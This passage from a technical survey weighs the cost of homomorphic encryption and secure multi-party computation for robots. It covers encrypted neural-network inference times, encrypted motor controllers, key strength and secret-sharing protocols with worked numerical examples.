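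Ebel, Garimella and Reagen (2023) built *Orion*, software that converts ordinary neural networks to run under FHE. In Orion, a convolution layer uses one level, an accurate ReLU uses 14, and a smoother substitute called SiLU uses 7. An encrypted value has only 10 levels after the server refreshes it, so an accurate ReLU requires another refresh partway through.

### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping refreshes an encrypted value. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *WHET*, a design for an FHE chip. The server first raises the modulus, which adds unwanted multiples of the old modulus to the encrypted numbers. It then rearranges the numbers with a large matrix multiplication, removes the unwanted multiples with a polynomial that approximates taking a remainder, and rearranges the numbers back. The whole process runs under encryption and itself uses 13 to 15 levels.

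The choice of activation function therefore strongly affects running time. Ebel and colleagues tested ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on one processor thread. With ReLU, it needed 37 bootstrappings and took 618 seconds. Switching to SiLU reduced this to 19 bootstrappings and 301 seconds, but lowered the unencrypted accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6%. Some developers retrain the network to use x², which needs only one multiplication.

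### Two kinds of FHE

Orion and most other recent systems for images use CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. CKKS works with approximate fractions and typically packs 32,768 of them into one ciphertext (encrypted block). A single operation acts on all of them at once, which greatly reduces the time per number.

Packing adds work because a convolution combines neighbouring pixels, which sit in different places in the block. To line them up, the server has to rotate the block, shifting every number by the same distance. A 3 by 3 pixel filter needs eight rotated copies of each input. Ran, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *FEnc²* that a rotation took 4.8 ms on a GPU, while multiplying a block by known weights took 0.15 ms. Rotations accounted for about 70% of the running time on 224 by 224 pixel images. *NeuJeans* (2023) cites an earlier system that spent over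 83% of its time on ReLU and bootstrapping. These shares overlap because bootstrapping also rotates blocks.

TFHE, the other main type, encrypts small whole numbers, usually one per ciphertext. Its bootstrapping can apply a lookup table while it removes the noise, so it can compute ReLU exactly instead of approximating it with a polynomial. For a 4-bit number, the ReLU table has 16 entries, which change the values from −8 to −1 to 0 and leave the rest the same.

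However, each neuron needs its own lookup, and every extra bit doubles the table. Sums also need more bits than their inputs. Adding 100 products of 4-bit numbers can produce a 15-bit result. Developers therefore quantise the network (round its numbers to a few bits), which loses some accuracy. Trieu and colleagues used TFHE-based software for their slow AlexNet test and found that its speed depended heavily on the number of bits.

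### How large is an encrypted camera image?

A typical CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each. Kim and colleagues give its size at the highest level as 24 MiB (about 25 MB). At the lowest level, with 50-bit coefficients, it would be 0.8 MB, but the server would have to bootstrap it before running the first layer. The table applies these sizes to colour images.

| Image | Unencrypted | Ciphertexts | Encrypted, lowest level | Encrypted, highest level |
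|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 pixels | 0.15 MB | 5 | 4.1 MB | 126 MB |
| 640 by 480 pixels | 0.92 MB | 29 | 24 MB | 730 MB |
| One image from a NEO camera | 27 MB | 811 | 0.66 GB | 20 GB |

Sending 30 of the smallest images a second would take about 1 gigabit per second at the lowest level and 30 gigabits per second at the highest. Without encryption or compression, the same images would take 0.036 gigabits per second. Ordinary image compression can't shrink the ciphertexts, because they look random. The robot can roughly halve the data it sends by replacing one of the two polynomials in each ciphertext with a short random seed, from which the server regenerates the polynomial.

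The robot must also create evaluation keys, which let the server rotate and multiply ciphertexts but not decrypt them. Jayashankar and colleagues put the total size of these keys at 10 to 50 GB for neural networks. Uploading them at 100 megabits per second would take 13 to 67 minutes, but the robot needs to do this only once per set of keys.

The server also needs a lot of memory, because it has to store the model's weights in the same bulky polynomial form. Networks such as ResNet-50 and MobileNet can need hundreds of gigabytes, even though MobileNet was designed for phones. The encoded weights of BERT-Base, a language model from 2018, take up 1.5 TB. Jayashankar and colleagues used repeated patterns in these weights to compress them to 16.6 GB.

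### The measured times

The systems in the table are all designed for 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The last column shows how much faster each would have to be to keep up with a camera that takes an image every 33 ms.

| Source | Network and task | Image size | Hardware | Time per image | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | ResNet-20, classification | 32 × 32 | Eight B200 GPUs | 0.298 s | 9 |
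| Jayashankar and colleagues | ResNet-20, classification | 32 × 32 | One B200 GPU | 0.456 s | 14 |
| Ran and colleagues | ResNet-18, classification | 224 × 224 | One RTX A6000 GPU | 240 s, in batches of 16 | 7,300 |
| Ling and colleagues | YOLOv5n, object detection | 512 × 512 | One processor thread | 2.5 hours | 270,000 |
| Ebel and colleagues | ResNet-50, classification | 224 × 224 | One processor thread | 9.0 hours | 980,000 |
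| Ebel and colleagues | YOLO-v1, object detection | 448 × 448 | One processor thread | 17.5 hours | 1.9 million |

The fastest results, which look close to what a robot needs, come from a very easy task. ResNet-20 has 0.27 million parameters and sorts 32 by 32 pixel images into ten classes. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels, and a useful network for images that size is much larger. Without encryption, one B200 GPU runs ResNet-20 in 2 ms.

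The 240 seconds is also an average over a batch of 16 images, and none of the results would be ready much before the full 64 minutes. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reached 8.86 seconds per thumbnail with ResNet-20, but only by processing 512 at once, which took about 76 minutes. Batching suits a data centre with many customers better than a moving robot, which needs the answer for its latest image.

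The two object-detection results come from slow hardware, so they overstate the gap. For ResNet-20 with ReLU, eight B200 GPUs were about 2,100 times as fast as Orion on one thread. If the same ratio held for YOLO-v1, an image would take about 30 seconds, which is still 900 times too long. This estimate is rough because a larger image gives the GPUs more work in parallel but also needs far more memory.

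Ling and colleagues' test did not include the final stage of YOLOv5n, which turns the network's output into boxes around objects. The robot could presumably run that stage itself after decryption. Replacing the activation functions lowered the network's score on a standard detection test from 28.0% to 25.7%.

Encrypted inference has also become faster on cheaper hardware. *DuetFHE* (2026) classified two thumbnails with ResNet-20 in 651 ms on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, using the x² activation and about 15 GB of memory. Each place in a CKKS block can hold a complex number, so the system puts one image in the real parts and the other in the imaginary parts. The second image adds almost no time, which would suit a robot with two cameras.

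Other types of processor are even slower. *NPUFHE* (2026) took 9.87 seconds for ResNet-20 on one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and *AscendFHE* (2026) took 10.11 seconds. These chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, but FHE uses long integers. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* (2026) moved the most common FHE calculation to a reprogrammable chip, which cut the time for ResNet-18 on 64 by 64 pixel images from 561 to 301 seconds.

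One advantage of FHE for real-time work is that it removes a source of jitter. The server can't read the data, so it can't skip steps for easy images and must run the same operations on every image. The network and the server's other work can still cause jitter.

### Would a dedicated chip be fast enough?

In early 2026, Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip that does only FHE arithmetic. 3DTested's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that it performed FHE operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon processor. Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* reports that the chip checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds in one demonstration, but calls it a proof of concept that is not yet useful.

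Neither report gives a time for a neural network, but dividing YOLO-v1's 17.5 hours by their speed-ups gives a rough estimate of 11 to 59 seconds. If the Xeon was using all 24 cores, the speed-up over Orion's single thread could be up to 24 times larger. Even then, the best case would be about half a second, which is 14 times too slow and assumes that the chip never has to wait for data from memory.

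Kim and colleagues' WHET is a design for a faster chip. Kim and colleagues report times of 33.1 to 239 ms for image classifiers that took Orion 301 to 1,447 seconds, and they call this real-time inference. The Orion times match its tests on images of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. The chip would process between four and 30 of these small images a second, and the higher rate is just enough to keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second. The same speed-ups would reduce YOLO-v1's time to 7 to 10 seconds, so object detection at a modest resolution would still have to be 200 to 300 times faster to reach that frame rate.

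Orion's ResNet-50 needs 351 bootstrappings for one 224 by 224 image. One B200 GPU takes 14.5 ms for each, so running them one after another would take about 5 seconds. WHET is the first design to bring a bootstrapping below a millisecond, but even at 0.5 ms each, 351 of them would take about 176 ms.

### Encrypted transformers

VLAs are built on transformers, which are harder to run under encryption than ResNet-20. Transformers use functions such as softmax, whose exponentials and division need polynomial substitutes. They also multiply encrypted matrices by each other.

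On eight B200 GPUs, Jayashankar and colleagues ran BERT-Base on 128 tokens in 8.8 seconds, with 997 bootstrappings. Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, needed 5,890 bootstrappings and 43 seconds to process a 128-token prompt and produce the first token of its answer. Unencrypted, the same step takes 0.02 seconds on one GPU. The researchers left efficient generation of further tokens to future work.

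No benchmark covers a VLA, but a rough estimate is possible for π0, which has about 3.3 billion parameters and takes in about 800 tokens. If running time rose in proportion to both numbers, processing one set of images would take about 110 seconds on the same eight GPUs. π0 would then need ten more passes to generate the actions. A robot that plays out one-second action chunks has about 380 ms to spare, and processing the images alone would take nearly 300 times that long.

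A robot can wait longer for a written plan, but a plan contains many tokens. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took 69 seconds for one encrypted step on an A100 GPU. At one step per token, a 200-token plan would take nearly four hours, and GPT-2 isn't capable enough to write a good plan.

### Could a robot carry the hardware?

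A household robot couldn't power the fastest hardware for long. The RTX 5090 is rated at 575 watts, nearly three times the average consumption of the entire NEO robot. At full power, it would empty NEO's battery in less than 90 minutes, even if the motors used nothing. One B200 is rated at about 1,000 watts, and eight of them would empty the battery in around six minutes.

Putting the hardware on the robot would also be pointless, since FHE protects nothing when the key and the computation are on the same robot. The robot only has to encrypt images and decrypt answers, and the server's owner pays for the remaining computation. More efficient chips would make the service cheaper, but wouldn't remove the network traffic or the delay.

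### Tasks that can wait

The results suggest that FHE is practical for small computations that a robot needs only occasionally. Ebel and colleagues ran a network with 0.1 million parameters on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits in 0.23 seconds on one processor thread. The network was shallow enough to need no bootstrapping. A robot could run a large vision network on board without encryption to reduce an image to a few hundred numbers, called features, then encrypt only those and send them to a small network on a server. *PRICE* divides the work similarly, but a nearby server extracts the features.

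This makes sense if the server has data that the robot can't store or isn't allowed to have. For example, a robot that finds an unfamiliar medicine box could look it up in a remote database without revealing which medicine the family takes. Kim and colleagues note that Apple already offers a private visual search based on homomorphic encryption. A robot in an apartment building could also compare a visitor's face with a list held by the building's manager. *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (2026) describes such a search. Multiplying the encrypted face by the stored ones takes most of the time. The whole search stays on the GPU because moving one ciphertext between the CPU's software and the GPU's can take tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

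At Ran and colleagues' speed, one GPU could classify 112 images of 224 by 224 pixels in eight hours overnight. That might be enough to check a day's photographs of a houseplant for disease, but not to review video, since a camera records 112 images in under four seconds. Simple motor controllers are a separate case because some need only a few multiplications and no ReLU.

In all these tasks, a wrong answer must not be dangerous. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that FHE keeps the data secret but doesn't show that the server ran the right model. A dishonest server could return an encrypted answer that the visitor is on the list, and the robot would decrypt it without detecting a problem.

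## Can a motor controller work on encrypted signals?

A motor controller can work on encrypted signals if it is simple. In simulation, a desktop computer has calculated motor commands from encrypted sensor readings in about 5 ms with a strong key, which would suit a loop that runs 100 times a second over a fast network. This technique, called encrypted control, rarely makes sense for a robot's own motors because the robot can do the same calculation itself in less time than it takes to encrypt one reading.

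### Two readings and two gains

Many motor controllers are linear, which means they multiply each sensor reading by a fixed number, called a gain, and add the results. The command is u = Kx, where x is the list of readings and K the gains. In encrypted control, the robot encrypts x, a server applies the gains without being able to read x, and the robot decrypts u.

Suppose a robot's elbow is 0.137 radians from its target and moving at −0.42 radians per second, and the gains are −8.3 and −1.27. Without encryption, the command is

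u = (−8.3) × 0.137 + (−1.27) × (−0.42) = −0.604

The ciphers in most of these experiments work with whole numbers. The robot therefore multiplies its readings by 100 and rounds them to 14 and −42, and the server multiplies its gains by 10 and rounds them to −83 and −13. Under encryption, the server then computes

(−83) × 14 + (−13) × (−42) = −616

The robot decrypts this and divides by 1,000 to get −0.616, an error of 2%. Scales ten times larger would remove the error here, but they would make the result 100 times larger, and every result must stay below the cipher's upper limit.

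An encrypted controller can remain stable even when its gains are rounded coarsely. Park and Kogiso (2026), in *Analysis of Dynamic-Key LWE-Based Encrypted Control Systems for Asymptotic Stability*, derived conditions under which a system stays stable despite rounding and encryption noise. In their example, they multiplied gains of −1.82, −1.21 and 0.36 by 1.16 and rounded them to −2, −1 and 0. The simulated system remained stable, although the third reading no longer had any effect because its gain was zero. With a fixed scale for the readings, the system settled slightly off target, which they corrected by enlarging the scale as the system approached the target.

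The choice of cipher determines what the server can do. With Paillier encryption, multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the hidden numbers, and raising an encrypted number to the power 83 multiplies the hidden number by 83. The server can compute the whole sum this way, but it has to know the gains. ElGamal encryption can hide the gains too, because it lets the server multiply two hidden numbers together. The server can't add hidden numbers, though, so the robot has to decrypt every product and do the additions itself. Ciphers based on learning with errors (LWE), which hide a number under a random mask and a little noise as in the toy FHE example, let the server do both.

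A linear controller avoids most of what makes encrypted neural networks slow. It has no ReLU to approximate, and the robot decrypts the result after a single round of multiplication, before much noise has built up. A controller with ten readings needs ten multiplications per command, whereas even the small ResNet-20 needed at least 19 bootstrappings per image in Ebel and colleagues' tests.

### When the controller has a memory

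Many controllers also need a memory. An arm holding a heavy pan sags unless its controller adds up the error over time and gradually pushes harder. Engineers call this stored information the controller's state. A minimal controller with state s and reading y might be

next s = 0.9s + y, with u = 2s

The server can't multiply an encrypted whole number by 0.9, so it multiplies by 9, which makes the scale ten times larger at each step. An ordinary program would drop the last digit each time, but most ciphers have no efficient way to do that to an encrypted number. With a 64-bit limit, the state overflows after about 19 steps, or 0.19 seconds at 100 Hz. The numbers then wrap around and the commands become meaningless. A 3,072-bit Paillier key would postpone this to about nine seconds. Bootstrapping could refresh the state, but one bootstrap takes 14.5 ms even on a B200 GPU.

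One remedy is to send the state back to the robot, which decrypts it, drops the extra digits and encrypts it again. Stobbe, Keijzer and Ferrari (2022), in *A Fully Homomorphic Encryption Scheme for Real-Time Safe Control*, did this for a small controller with five state values. Each encrypted number was 32 KB, and 14 of them crossed the link in every cycle. At 100 cycles a second, that comes to about 370 megabits per second.

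Another remedy is to reset the state to zero before it overflows, as Tran, Farokhi and colleagues (2019) propose in *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption Based Secure Feedback Control*. This needs no extra messages, but each reset erases the information stored in the state, so the arm with the pan would dip every time.

Kim, Shim and Han (2019), in *Dynamic Controller that Operates over Homomorphically Encrypted Data for Infinite Time Horizon*, showed how to run the controller indefinitely. They proved that any linear controller can be rewritten so that the server multiplies the state only by whole numbers. In the example above, u = 2s, so 0.1s is the same as 0.05u, and the controller becomes

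next s = s − 0.05u + y

This gives the same result, but the server multiplies the state by 1, so the scale stays fixed. The fraction applies only to u, which the robot has to decrypt anyway and can re-encrypt at a suitable scale. The robot returns one number per motor instead of the whole state. With an LWE cipher, noise still enters the state at every step, but Kim, Shim and Han showed that a stable feedback loop corrects for it as it would for a small push on the arm.

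Song, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Taking Advantage of Rational Canonical Form for Faster Ring-LWE based Encrypted Controller*, use controllers that work in whole numbers from the start, so the robot doesn't need to return even the command. They also rearranged the controller so that most of each update is a simple shift, which their cipher performs with almost no computation. For a controller with eight state values, this cut slow encrypted multiplications per step from 31 to 6, and the average time from 21.8 to 4.67 ms.

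Whole-number controllers have a drawback if the connection fails, because multiplying old information by a nonzero whole number never makes it fade, as multiplying by 0.9 would. The state of Song and colleagues' pendulum controller grows by a factor of about 4.2 per step (the largest root of its characteristic polynomial) unless new readings correct it. If the readings stopped for half a second while the server kept updating, the state would grow more than a millionfold, and the robot would have to restart the controller before using its commands again.

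### From a slow robot to fast pendulums

Tran and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a Raspberry Pi steered a two-wheeled robot with an encrypted controller. The test was easy because the robot moved slowly and a late command only made it slower. A legged robot or a balancing rod falls if a command arrives late, and an ordinary computer's operating system can delay the calculation unpredictably.

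Tran and colleagues therefore used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a developer can configure for one task so that the task takes the same time in every cycle. Their FPGA kept a real rod upright by sending 500 commands a second, even after pushes tilted it by 20 degrees. Encrypting readings and decrypting commands, which a robot has to do itself, took the longest. The server's computation was faster because it raises numbers to much smaller powers.

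Stobbe and colleagues' FPGA design balanced a simulated double pendulum, one rod hinged on top of another. They rewrote the cipher so that encrypted multiplication needs only additions and bit operations, because an FPGA has few circuits for multiplying. Earlier fully homomorphic controllers produced 2 to 10 commands a second. This one could produce about 1,250, though the control loop ran only 100 times a second.

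Takanashi, Teranishi and Kogiso (2023), in *Secure Motion-Copying via Homomorphic Encryption*, tested encrypted control on real robot arms. A person moved one arm while a second copied it, and the system stored 15 seconds of encrypted angles and forces so that the second arm could replay the movement later. The server could enlarge the movement without decrypting it by multiplying every stored value by an encrypted factor. The cipher, ElGamal, can multiply encrypted values but not add them, so the arm's own computer had to decrypt as many as 88 products per cycle and add them.

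In *Encrypted Coordinate Transformation via Parallelized Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption for Robotic Teleoperation*, Kwon, Kosieradzki and colleagues steered an industrial arm with a virtual-reality hand controller. An encrypted calculation converted the hand controller's position into a target for the arm. At the longest key setting, running the multiplications in parallel cut the median calculation time from 7.7 to 1.1 ms, and the arm's median deviation from its path fell from 42 to 19 mm. At the shortest setting, the calculation took only 0.2 ms but the deviation was still 16 mm, so encryption was probably not the main cause. The whole calculation ran inside one program, so these times include no network delay.

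### Predictive control and learned policies

Later work has moved beyond fixed gains to model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and picks the best command that respects limits such as a motor's maximum speed. It normally solves an optimisation problem in every cycle, which is hard to do under encryption. An engineer can solve the problem in advance for every situation, which produces a list of regions, each with its own linear formula, but the server would then need to compare encrypted numbers to find the right region.

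Holaza, Kalúz and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Security*, replaced a controller with 14 such regions by one polynomial in x, x² and x³. The device being controlled computes these powers and encrypts them, and the server only multiplies them by encrypted coefficients and adds the results. On a laboratory device in which a fan bends a flexible sensor, the server's calculation took 3.4 ms on average and 6.3 ms at most. That left at least 3.7 ms of each 10 ms cycle for encryption, communication and decryption.

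The simplified polynomial performed 56% worse than the original by the controller's own performance measure. The published polynomial is also almost linear, since the squared and cubed terms contribute about 2% of the command at the edge of the permitted range (x = 4). That command is −9, although the stated limit is 1, so the paper may contain a misprint or an unexplained change of units. The device has a single state value, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a seven-joint arm.

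A server could help run or train a policy that a robot learns by trial and error. *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) focuses on training because it can happen offline, whereas bootstrapping makes FHE too slow for many real-time uses. *Relative Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Encrypted Policy Synthesis* (2025) also proposes an encrypted training method. Running a neural-network policy on encrypted data would be too slow for balance control, since even Ebel and colleagues' small digit classifier took as long as 230 cycles of a balance loop.

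### What the keys are worth

A 128-bit key gives 128-bit security only if no attack is much faster than trying every key. That holds for AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, but Paillier and ElGamal keys have a mathematical structure that allows faster attacks. An attacker can break Paillier by factoring the key into its two primes. Researchers factored a 512-bit number of this kind in 1999 and an 829-bit one in 2020. Breaking ElGamal requires computing a discrete logarithm, which researchers have done for a 795-bit prime. By the usual rule of thumb, both ciphers need keys of about 3,072 bits for 128-bit security.

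| Experiment | What it controlled | Cipher and key | Timing | Strength of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Real pendulum | Paillier, 256 bits | 2 ms cycle | Breakable |
| Stobbe and colleagues | Simulated double pendulum | LWE, dimension 7 | 10 ms cycle | Very weak |
| Takanashi and colleagues | Real robot arms | ElGamal, 128 bits | 20 ms cycle | Breakable |
| Kwon and colleagues | Real industrial arm | Dyer's scheme, 1,024-bit prime | 1.1 ms median calculation | No level given |
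| Song and colleagues | Simulated pendulum | Ring-LWE, dimension 8,192 | 50 ms cycle, 6 ms longest calculation | 128 bits |
| Holaza and colleagues | Real fan device | BFV (a ring-LWE cipher), dimension 4,096 | 10 ms cycle, 6.3 ms longest server calculation | No level given |
| Park and Kogiso | Simulated system with three readings | LWE, dimension 7 | 0.75 ms average calculation | 128 bits under a narrow assumption |

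Takanashi and colleagues chose their key length with real-time computing in mind, so their 20 ms cycle is little evidence of how fast ElGamal would run with a secure key. Longer keys can be much slower. Tran and colleagues had to lengthen their cycle from 2 to 10 ms when they increased the key from 256 to 512 bits. If the time rose with the square of the key length from there, a 3,072-bit key would take about 360 ms on the same design, which is far too long between commands to keep a rod balanced.

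Kwon and colleagues' "security parameter" is the length of one secret prime, not a level of security. By their formulas, a setting of 256 gives a public modulus of about 410 bits, which an attacker could factor. A setting of 1,024 gives a modulus of about 5,200 bits, which is far too long to factor, but they don't estimate how well the cipher resists other attacks.

The security of LWE ciphers depends heavily on the dimension, the number of secret values in the key. Practical schemes use hundreds or thousands. Stobbe and colleagues used seven. The size of each encrypted number in their scheme grows with roughly the square of the dimension, so raising it to 700 would increase the traffic from 370 megabits to almost 3 terabits per second.

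Park and Kogiso also used a dimension of seven but report 128-bit security, an estimate that assumes an attacker has only seven ciphertexts. The key changes at every step, which helps against someone listening on the network. But the server generates the same changes and stores the encrypted gains, each of which contains 320 noisy equations in the same seven unknowns. The server's operator could probably solve them. Park and Kogiso assume the server is honest, but there is little reason to encrypt a robot's readings for a trusted server.

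Song and colleagues therefore provide the best evidence that strong encryption can be fast enough. Holaza and colleagues may have reached the same level of security, since a dimension of 4,096 allows 128-bit security if the modulus is small enough. Song and colleagues' longest calculation, including encryption and decryption, took 6 ms on a desktop processor. That is too slow for the 5 ms cycle of Helix 02's joint targets, but it would leave 4 ms for the network in a 10 ms cycle. An encrypted reading is about 115 KB at their settings, so 100 cycles a second would need about 92 megabits per second in each direction.

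LWE ciphers should also resist quantum computers. Park and Kogiso note that progress in quantum computing raises doubts about the long-term security of Paillier and ElGamal. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so a robot maker would do well to choose a design that lets it replace the cipher.

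### When would a robot need this?

A robot can usually run a linear controller itself. The calculation takes at most a few dozen multiplications, and the robot already holds the readings and uses the resulting command. Sending the calculation to another computer adds encryption, decryption and a network delay, and saves the robot almost no computation.

Encrypted control doesn't hide the gains from the robot's owner either. An owner who controls the robot can record the readings and the decrypted commands. If the controller has two gains, two cycles usually give enough equations to solve for both, apart from rounding error. A controller with memory takes longer to work out, but the owner can record for as long as necessary.

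The encryption also does not prevent tampering. Anyone who intercepts an ElGamal-encrypted command can double it without knowing what it is. *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System* (2024) describes attacks that exploit this property, using a pair of encrypted robot arms in Atlanta and Tokyo. Ordinary message authentication would stop an outsider but not a dishonest server, so the robot still needs a local check that keeps every command within safe limits.

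A server is more useful for work that the robot can't do alone. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues reviewed research from 2012 to 2026 in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* and concluded that cloud help is most compelling for long-term planning, data-heavy tasks and the coordination of many machines. But planning tends to need comparisons and optimisation, which are hard to do on encrypted data. Holaza and colleagues had to reduce a planner to a short polynomial even for a device with one state value.

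Stored movements are a better fit, because a factory might want to keep a skilled worker's technique on a rented server without letting the server's operator copy it. Even then, Takanashi and colleagues point out that the robot could decrypt the movement when it arrives and run an ordinary controller, which needn't work on encrypted signals. Homomorphic encryption is needed only if the server has to change the movement, for example to suit a larger arm, and the robot could often make that change itself.

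The case for encrypted control is strongest when several parties don't want to share their data. *Encrypted control for networked systems* (2020) lists cooperative controllers among the field's milestones. Delivery robots from rival companies could use one to keep their distance in a hospital corridor without revealing their routes to the server or each other. The controller could run a few times a second, while each robot handled its own balance and emergency stops.

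Using two independent servers can avoid some of these difficulties. *Client-Aided Secure Two-Party Computation of Dynamic Controllers* (2025) describes a secret-sharing protocol that runs any linear controller with memory, without decrypting its state or re-encrypting its commands. The paper describes secret sharing as generally more efficient than homomorphic encryption, but the servers must not pool their shares.

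## What does secure multi-party computation cost when one party is a robot?

Secure multi-party computation (SMPC) mostly uses ordinary arithmetic, but the parties must exchange messages throughout the calculation. Small calculations can be fast. Two robots need about 3 ms of computing to check whether they have seen the same place, but classifying one image with a mid-sized vision transformer takes about a minute, even with a compressed model and a 3-gigabit network.

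### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

Suppose a robot holds the number 7 and a server holds 5, and each must keep its number secret from the other. All arithmetic wraps around at 101. The robot picks 60 at random, keeps it, and sends the server 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which wraps around to 7. The server likewise splits 5 into 73, which it keeps, and 33, which it sends to the robot. Each piece on its own is random, so neither party can work out the other's number from the piece it receives.

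To add the secrets, each party adds its own two pieces. The robot gets 60 + 33 = 93, and the server gets 48 + 73 = 121, which wraps around to 20. Together these make 113, which wraps around to 12. The parties exchange nothing until they reveal the result, so sums add little overhead. Federated learning can use the same method to add up model updates.

Multiplication is harder because (60 + 48) × (33 + 73) includes products such as 60 × 73, whose factors belong to different parties. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, each split between the parties in advance so that neither knows any of them.

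| | Robot's piece | Server's piece | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| y | 33 | 73 | 5 |
| a | 80 | 25 | 4 |
| b | 50 | 60 | 9 |
| c = ab | 90 | 47 | 36 |

1. Each party subtracts its piece of a from its piece of x, and its piece of b from its piece of y, and sends both results to the other. Both parties now know that x − a = 3 and y − b = −4. Since a and b are random and secret, this doesn't reveal x or y.
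2. The product xy equals c + 3b − 4a + 3 × (−4). Each party computes this with its own pieces, but only the robot includes the last term. The robot gets 90 + 150 − 320 − 12 = −92, which wraps around to 9. The server gets 47 + 180 − 100 = 127, which wraps around to 26.
3. The two results add up to 35, which is 7 × 5.

Each multiplication uses up one triple and takes one round of messages, but the parties can do many independent multiplications in the same round. A special triple lets them multiply two long lists entry by entry and add up the products in one round (Fishberg, Jia and How, 2026, *CILC*). A trusted server can hand out triples before the robots set off. Without that server, the robots have to generate the triples together, which takes orders of magnitude more time and data than the calculation itself. Many published running times leave out this preparation.

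### Why a ReLU takes several rounds

To apply a ReLU, the parties need to know whether a hidden number is negative, which neither can tell from its own piece. For example, if the pieces are added modulo 101 and 51 to 100 stand for −50 to −1, then 60 and 48 add up to 7, but 60 and 30 add up to 90, which stands for −11.

Real systems often use 64-bit numbers, whose top bit gives the sign. To find that bit, the parties add their pieces in binary without revealing them, and each carry depends on the bits below it. Combining the carries in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, takes six levels for 64 bits, and each level needs a round of multiplications. With the steps before and after, a ReLU takes roughly ten rounds. All the ReLUs in a layer can share those rounds, so the number of rounds grows with the number of layers, while the amount of data grows with the number of neurons.

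Garbled circuits avoid most of these rounds by sending more data. As *Snail* (Choncholas, Kachana and colleagues, 2024) describes them, one party writes the calculation as a network of logic gates and gives every wire two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts each gate's output keys with that gate's input keys and sends the result to the second party. The second party decrypts the circuit gate by gate, holding one key per wire without knowing which bit it stands for. A protocol called oblivious transfer gives it the keys for its own inputs without revealing those inputs to the sender. The number of rounds stays small however deep the circuit is, but a single floating-point multiplication takes 4,979 gates.

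### Round trips and a robot's deadlines

The time for an SMPC calculation is roughly

local computing + rounds × round-trip time + data ÷ bandwidth

A network with ten ReLU layers needs about 100 rounds. The rounds alone take 0.5 seconds if a round trip takes 5 ms, and 5 seconds if it takes 50 ms. If both parties always send at the same moment, each round takes about half a round trip, which halves these times. The table shows how many full round trips fit into the time available in different parts of a robot, ignoring the time needed to compute and transfer data.

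| Part of the robot | Time available | Rounds at 5 ms | Rounds at 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and contact | 1 ms | 0 | 0 |
| Joint targets | 5 ms | 1 | 0 |
| Camera image | 33 ms | 6 | 0 |
| Spare time in a one-second action chunk | 380 ms | 76 | 7 |
| Written plan | 2.5 s | 500 | 50 |

Measurements confirm that round-trip time strongly affects small models run under SMPC. *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (2026) presents a system that runs most of a model locally and only a small final part under SMPC. Raising the round-trip time from 1 to 40 ms increased SMPC's share of the running time from about 60% to 95%. The local part took as long as before, so the whole calculation must have taken eight or nine times as long.

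A moving robot has a less reliable connection, and every round has to wait for the last message to arrive. If the network loses 1% of messages and each round takes one message in each direction, 87% of 100-round calculations lose at least one message. A 100-round calculation loses two on average, which adds 0.4 seconds if each resend takes 200 ms.

If the robot drives out of range, the other party is left with random pieces and can't finish the computation. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (2025) notes that SMPC protocols traditionally assume a fixed set of parties, which doesn't suit cars that keep connecting to different roadside stations. Some forms of secret sharing tolerate a dropout because they need only some of the pieces, such as any two of three, but then two colluding parties can recover the secret.

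A robot can avoid most of these problems by leaving the calculation to two servers with a fast link between them. It sends each server one piece of the image and combines the two pieces of the answer, which takes one round trip over its own connection. At 64 bits per colour value, each piece of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image is 1.2 MB. The robot can replace one server's piece with a short random seed, so the upload takes about 0.1 seconds at 100 megabits per second. The family has to trust the two operators not to combine their pieces.

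### More parties, and parties that cheat

In *Private Multiparty Perception for Navigation*, Lu, Chiquier and Vondrick (2022) measured the cost of adding parties. Their simulated vehicle had to reach a goal in a small maze of streets, where security cameras could see obstacles that it couldn't. Each camera reduced its image to 32 numbers locally, and only a network with about 46,000 parameters ran under SMPC. The vehicle chose correctly in 97% of tests, compared with 74% with only a map.

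Processing a batch of 100 decisions on a GPU took 0.28 ms without protection, 150 ms with two parties and 420 ms with five. On a CPU, it took 230 ms with two parties and 1,300 ms with five. A single decision wouldn't be 100 times faster, because it needs as many rounds of communication as the batch. Lu and colleagues say that delay on wide-area networks is an important barrier to real use. The method could suit a robot choosing its next corridor, but the tests used only stationary obstacles, so they don't show whether it could avoid a moving person.

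These times assume semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages. That assumption is hard to justify for robots, because an intruder who takes one over can change its software. Stronger protocols attach a tag to every hidden value, and the tag is computed with a key that no single party knows. If a party alters its piece of a value, the tag no longer matches and the honest party stops.

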